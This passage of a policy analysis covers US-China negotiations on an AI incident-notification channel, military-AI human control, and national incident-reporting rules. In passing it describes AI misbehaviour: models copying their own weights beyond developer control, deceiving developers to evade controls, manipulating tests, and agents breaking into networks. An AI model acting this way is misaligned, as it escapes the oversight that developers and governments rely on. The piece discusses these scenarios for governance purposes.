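Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared it in New York a few days earlier. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The Biden administration had already held a round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.

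As negotiators, Bessent and He have the advantage of being able to reach their presidents quickly, which a testing institute cannot do. But they also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their work on AI.

Each government then published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
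| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House added that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not use it. Neither text defines an incident, and this matters more than the difference in names, which is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology.

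The two governments also presented the agreement differently. On 24 September, a few hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, whether Beijing had moved towards the narrower American approach. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. China can therefore accept a direct channel to Washington while still maintaining that the UN should have the main role.

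### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Bessent raised expectations for the next summit in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could have brought the dialogue much closer to the red lines on weapons uplift and autonomous replication.

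Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

Bessent described the most concrete result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his narrower version, that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The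 new understanding seems to cover many more decisions but is less clear.

Bessent's two versions differ, since "any military decisions" covers far more than major operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The Chinese account does not mention limits on military systems, and no written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

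This limit covers how armies use AI, so it would not affect a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco releasing a chatbot. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because from the outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software ordered.

Trump described the outcome more broadly. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the trip he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the summit he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are compatible if he meant that each country would write its own rules and exchange information with the other, which is close to national enforcement with international reporting. He may not have had a specific arrangement in mind.

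### Whether the channel works yet

In mid-November the channel was not yet operational, and the two governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Nothing published from the Shenzhen summit answered either question. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel.

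The two governments had scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. It is not publicly clear whether it took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen within the promised month, but officials would still need to meet to agree on definitions and contact numbers.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit near Miami, due on 14 and 15 December. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi confirmed in September that they would meet for a fourth time that year at a summit in the United States. Rules for the channel would be easy to announce there because neither president would have to restrain a company.

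Tensions between the United States and China may hinder negotiations. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained that this and other American measures departed from the leaders' consensus, according to United Daily News.

The two militaries already have an established channel in their maritime talks, which rest on a 1998 agreement. Since 2014 they have also had written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules that year (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*). But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and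 it did not resume them until 2024. If the AI channel also closes whenever the governments quarrel, it may be unavailable when a misunderstanding is most dangerous.

### What companies must report at home

Lee and Hedlin think the more urgent problem is that leading developers in both countries do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord also contains no duty to notify regulators and no deadline for doing so.

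The main rules elsewhere differ a great deal:

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice, for companies that sign its safety chapter | A model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days | The same |
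| | A death | 10 days | The same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered weights; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in an imminent danger |
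| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, since November 2025 | Damage to networks or data above a set size, such as a leak of a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure | The provincial internet regulator, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure |
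| US federal law | No specific duty | None | Nobody |

China's rules require by far the fastest reporting. When a provincial office receives a report of a major incident, it has one hour to inform the national regulator. But the rules deal with damaged networks and lost data, so they can miss a dangerous model that has not yet caused any damage.

All these deadlines start only after somebody has noticed a problem, which took OpenAI weeks in the Medicare case.

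Under the American arrangement, incident reports also may not reach the officials who negotiate with China. A developer in San Francisco might have to inform the EU's AI Office within five days and New York within three, but it does not have to inform the Treasury, which leads the talks. California may forward a report to the federal government but does not have to, so the EU could learn of an American incident before the federal government does. Before forwarding a report, California must give serious weight to trade secrets, national security and the company's cybersecurity.

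Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways for companies to report breaches, hacks and other AI incidents to the government. Lee and Hedlin point out that the force is not a regulator, so someone else would have to make its recommendations binding.

### Where the 25-point result stops

Suppose first that the developer is in San Francisco. Its uplift study has hurt nobody, so the company has no incident to report under California's or New York's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But the study is about what other people could do with the model after release, so the company could reasonably leave it out, and the results would then stay inside the company. California would learn more from the risk assessment the company must publish with the model, which the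 Chinese government can also read.

If the developer is in Hangzhou, the result also stops inside the company, because the study has not damaged any network and the tests for filing a chatbot do not cover weapons uplift. Officials who visit the laboratory might ask about it, though, and the company would have to be very careful about what it concealed. The result could then reach Beijing within a day, but it would probably go no further, because China and the United States have not agreed on any threshold that would require one to tell the other.

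For the result to reach the other government, both countries would need a domestic duty to report it and a shared threshold below 25 points. If the company had 24 hours to inform a national office, and that office had another 24 to inform its foreign counterpart, the foreign government would learn of the result 19 days before the release. It could take precautions at home, but only the developer and the developer's own government could delay the release.

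The rules apply differently to the red line on autonomous replication. If a model copied its weights to a rented server and the company deleted the copy before anyone was harmed, the European code would explicitly cover the incident, although lawyers dispute how far EU law reaches models that are still in testing. California would require a report only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. China's measures would apply only if the damage was large enough. A rule written for red lines would have to name the forbidden event, whatever damage it caused.

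### What counts as an incident

Critics can fairly question the channel's purpose. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, wondered whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

A case from the war with Iran shows how wide the term could be. In September CNN reported that an American military analyst had used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and that the chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the error. This kind of mistake could start a war, even though no model had escaped and no developer had broken a rule. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese commentator, suggests that this near miss led to the channel. The dates fit, but neither government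 has linked the two, and the Pentagon would not comment on the story.

Wang also identifies a dispute over who decides which incidents qualify. The American proposal concerned serious threats to national security, and each country could judge for itself which of its incidents met that standard. One side might then send ten notices a year and the other none, and both could claim to have complied. Wang expects China to insist on reciprocity.

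A short list of events would avoid much of this argument. It might start with an agent from one country entering a computer in the other without permission, and a model copying itself beyond its developer's control. Officials can check for both without measuring anyone's chances of making a weapon. The list would also cover the situation that most worries Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, in which agents from one country get into sensitive infrastructure in the other, whose government cannot tell whether it is under attack.

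Even with a list, a government that had carried out a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to falsely blame a runaway agent. The government receiving the notice would want logs and proof that the agent had stopped, so the rules should specify what evidence comes with a notice.

### Secrets and weakness

A notice can reveal how advanced a laboratory is and that it has lost control of something. Each government has recent reasons to expect the other to exploit this. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up and its investors over alleged theft of trade secrets, which China's commerce ministry calls baseless. Bessent said after Shenzhen that attacks using AI come from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous". He overlooked the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out. His remarks also give Chinese officials little reason to expect Washington to respond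 calmly to an honest report.

A useful incident notice can be very short. It could give the time, the kind of system, the networks affected, what the government has done and whom to call. It need not name the developer or describe the model's design. The United States and China could also promise to keep notices confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions. That promise would be fragile on the US side, because Congress can demand information from the administration and pass its own sanctions.

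Secrecy is a bigger problem for crossed thresholds than for incidents. Beijing reveals little by admitting that an agent is Chinese if the agent has already broken into an American network. But when a model crosses a threshold during a test in Hangzhou, Washington may have no way to find out except through Beijing's notice. Governments might therefore start by reporting incidents, and add crossed thresholds once they have seen how the other side treats a notice.

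### Silence without a penalty

The September agreement sets no penalty for a government that stays silent about an incident, and a penalty would require some way to prove that the government knew about it. The nuclear and health notification agreements have the same weakness.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, has a partial answer. She once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the body that grades countries on money laundering. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two rivals need to agree only on which catastrophes neither wants. Her proposal would work roughly as follows:

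1. The governments agree on warning signs that appear before a red line. Examples are AI taking over a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, and an unusual increase in computing power.
2. They also agree in advance which kinds of development must slow or pause if these signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up.
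3. They make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side is better off complying.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She argues that a government will restrain its own companies only if it has enough confidence that the other government is doing the same, and that this confidence doesn't have to come from goodwill.

The second step goes beyond the minimal model because it would require a state to impose a pause as well as notify its rival. The pause also makes it a better response to the 25-point result. If the agreed signs included a gain of 20 points, the developer would have to stop while it improved its safeguards, and a competitor in the other country would face the same rule.

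Detection is the harder part of her proposal. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large new data centre, but mainly the developer knows how much research an AI system does and whether it manipulates its tests. Washington and Beijing would each depend on the other's companies to report honestly to their own government. Penalties are easier to imagine. A government that caught the other cheating could end its own restraint or limit trade, though it might hesitate to do either on uncertain evidence.

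Lee and Hedlin start with what each country must set up before the channel can carry useful information. In the United States, they want binding tests for the most advanced models and outside auditors with a duty to report. An industry body or a government agency would choose and pay the auditors. The White House could publish its current testing framework and make it binding, or work with Congress on a law such as the FRONTIER Act.

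The proposal would divide the work in China among several bodies. The internet regulator would define what companies have to report and how, and technical institutes would develop the tests. The planning commission would assess the effects on investment, and the commerce ministry would keep control of technology exports. This division looks workable in principle, but someone would still have to decide when to report a test result to Washington, and each body would have its own reason to delay.

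Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the Shenzhen summit, proposes that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could then compare these duties even in a year without incidents. American negotiators would also have to explain which of the duties are binding, which would expose the gap that Lee and Hedlin describe.
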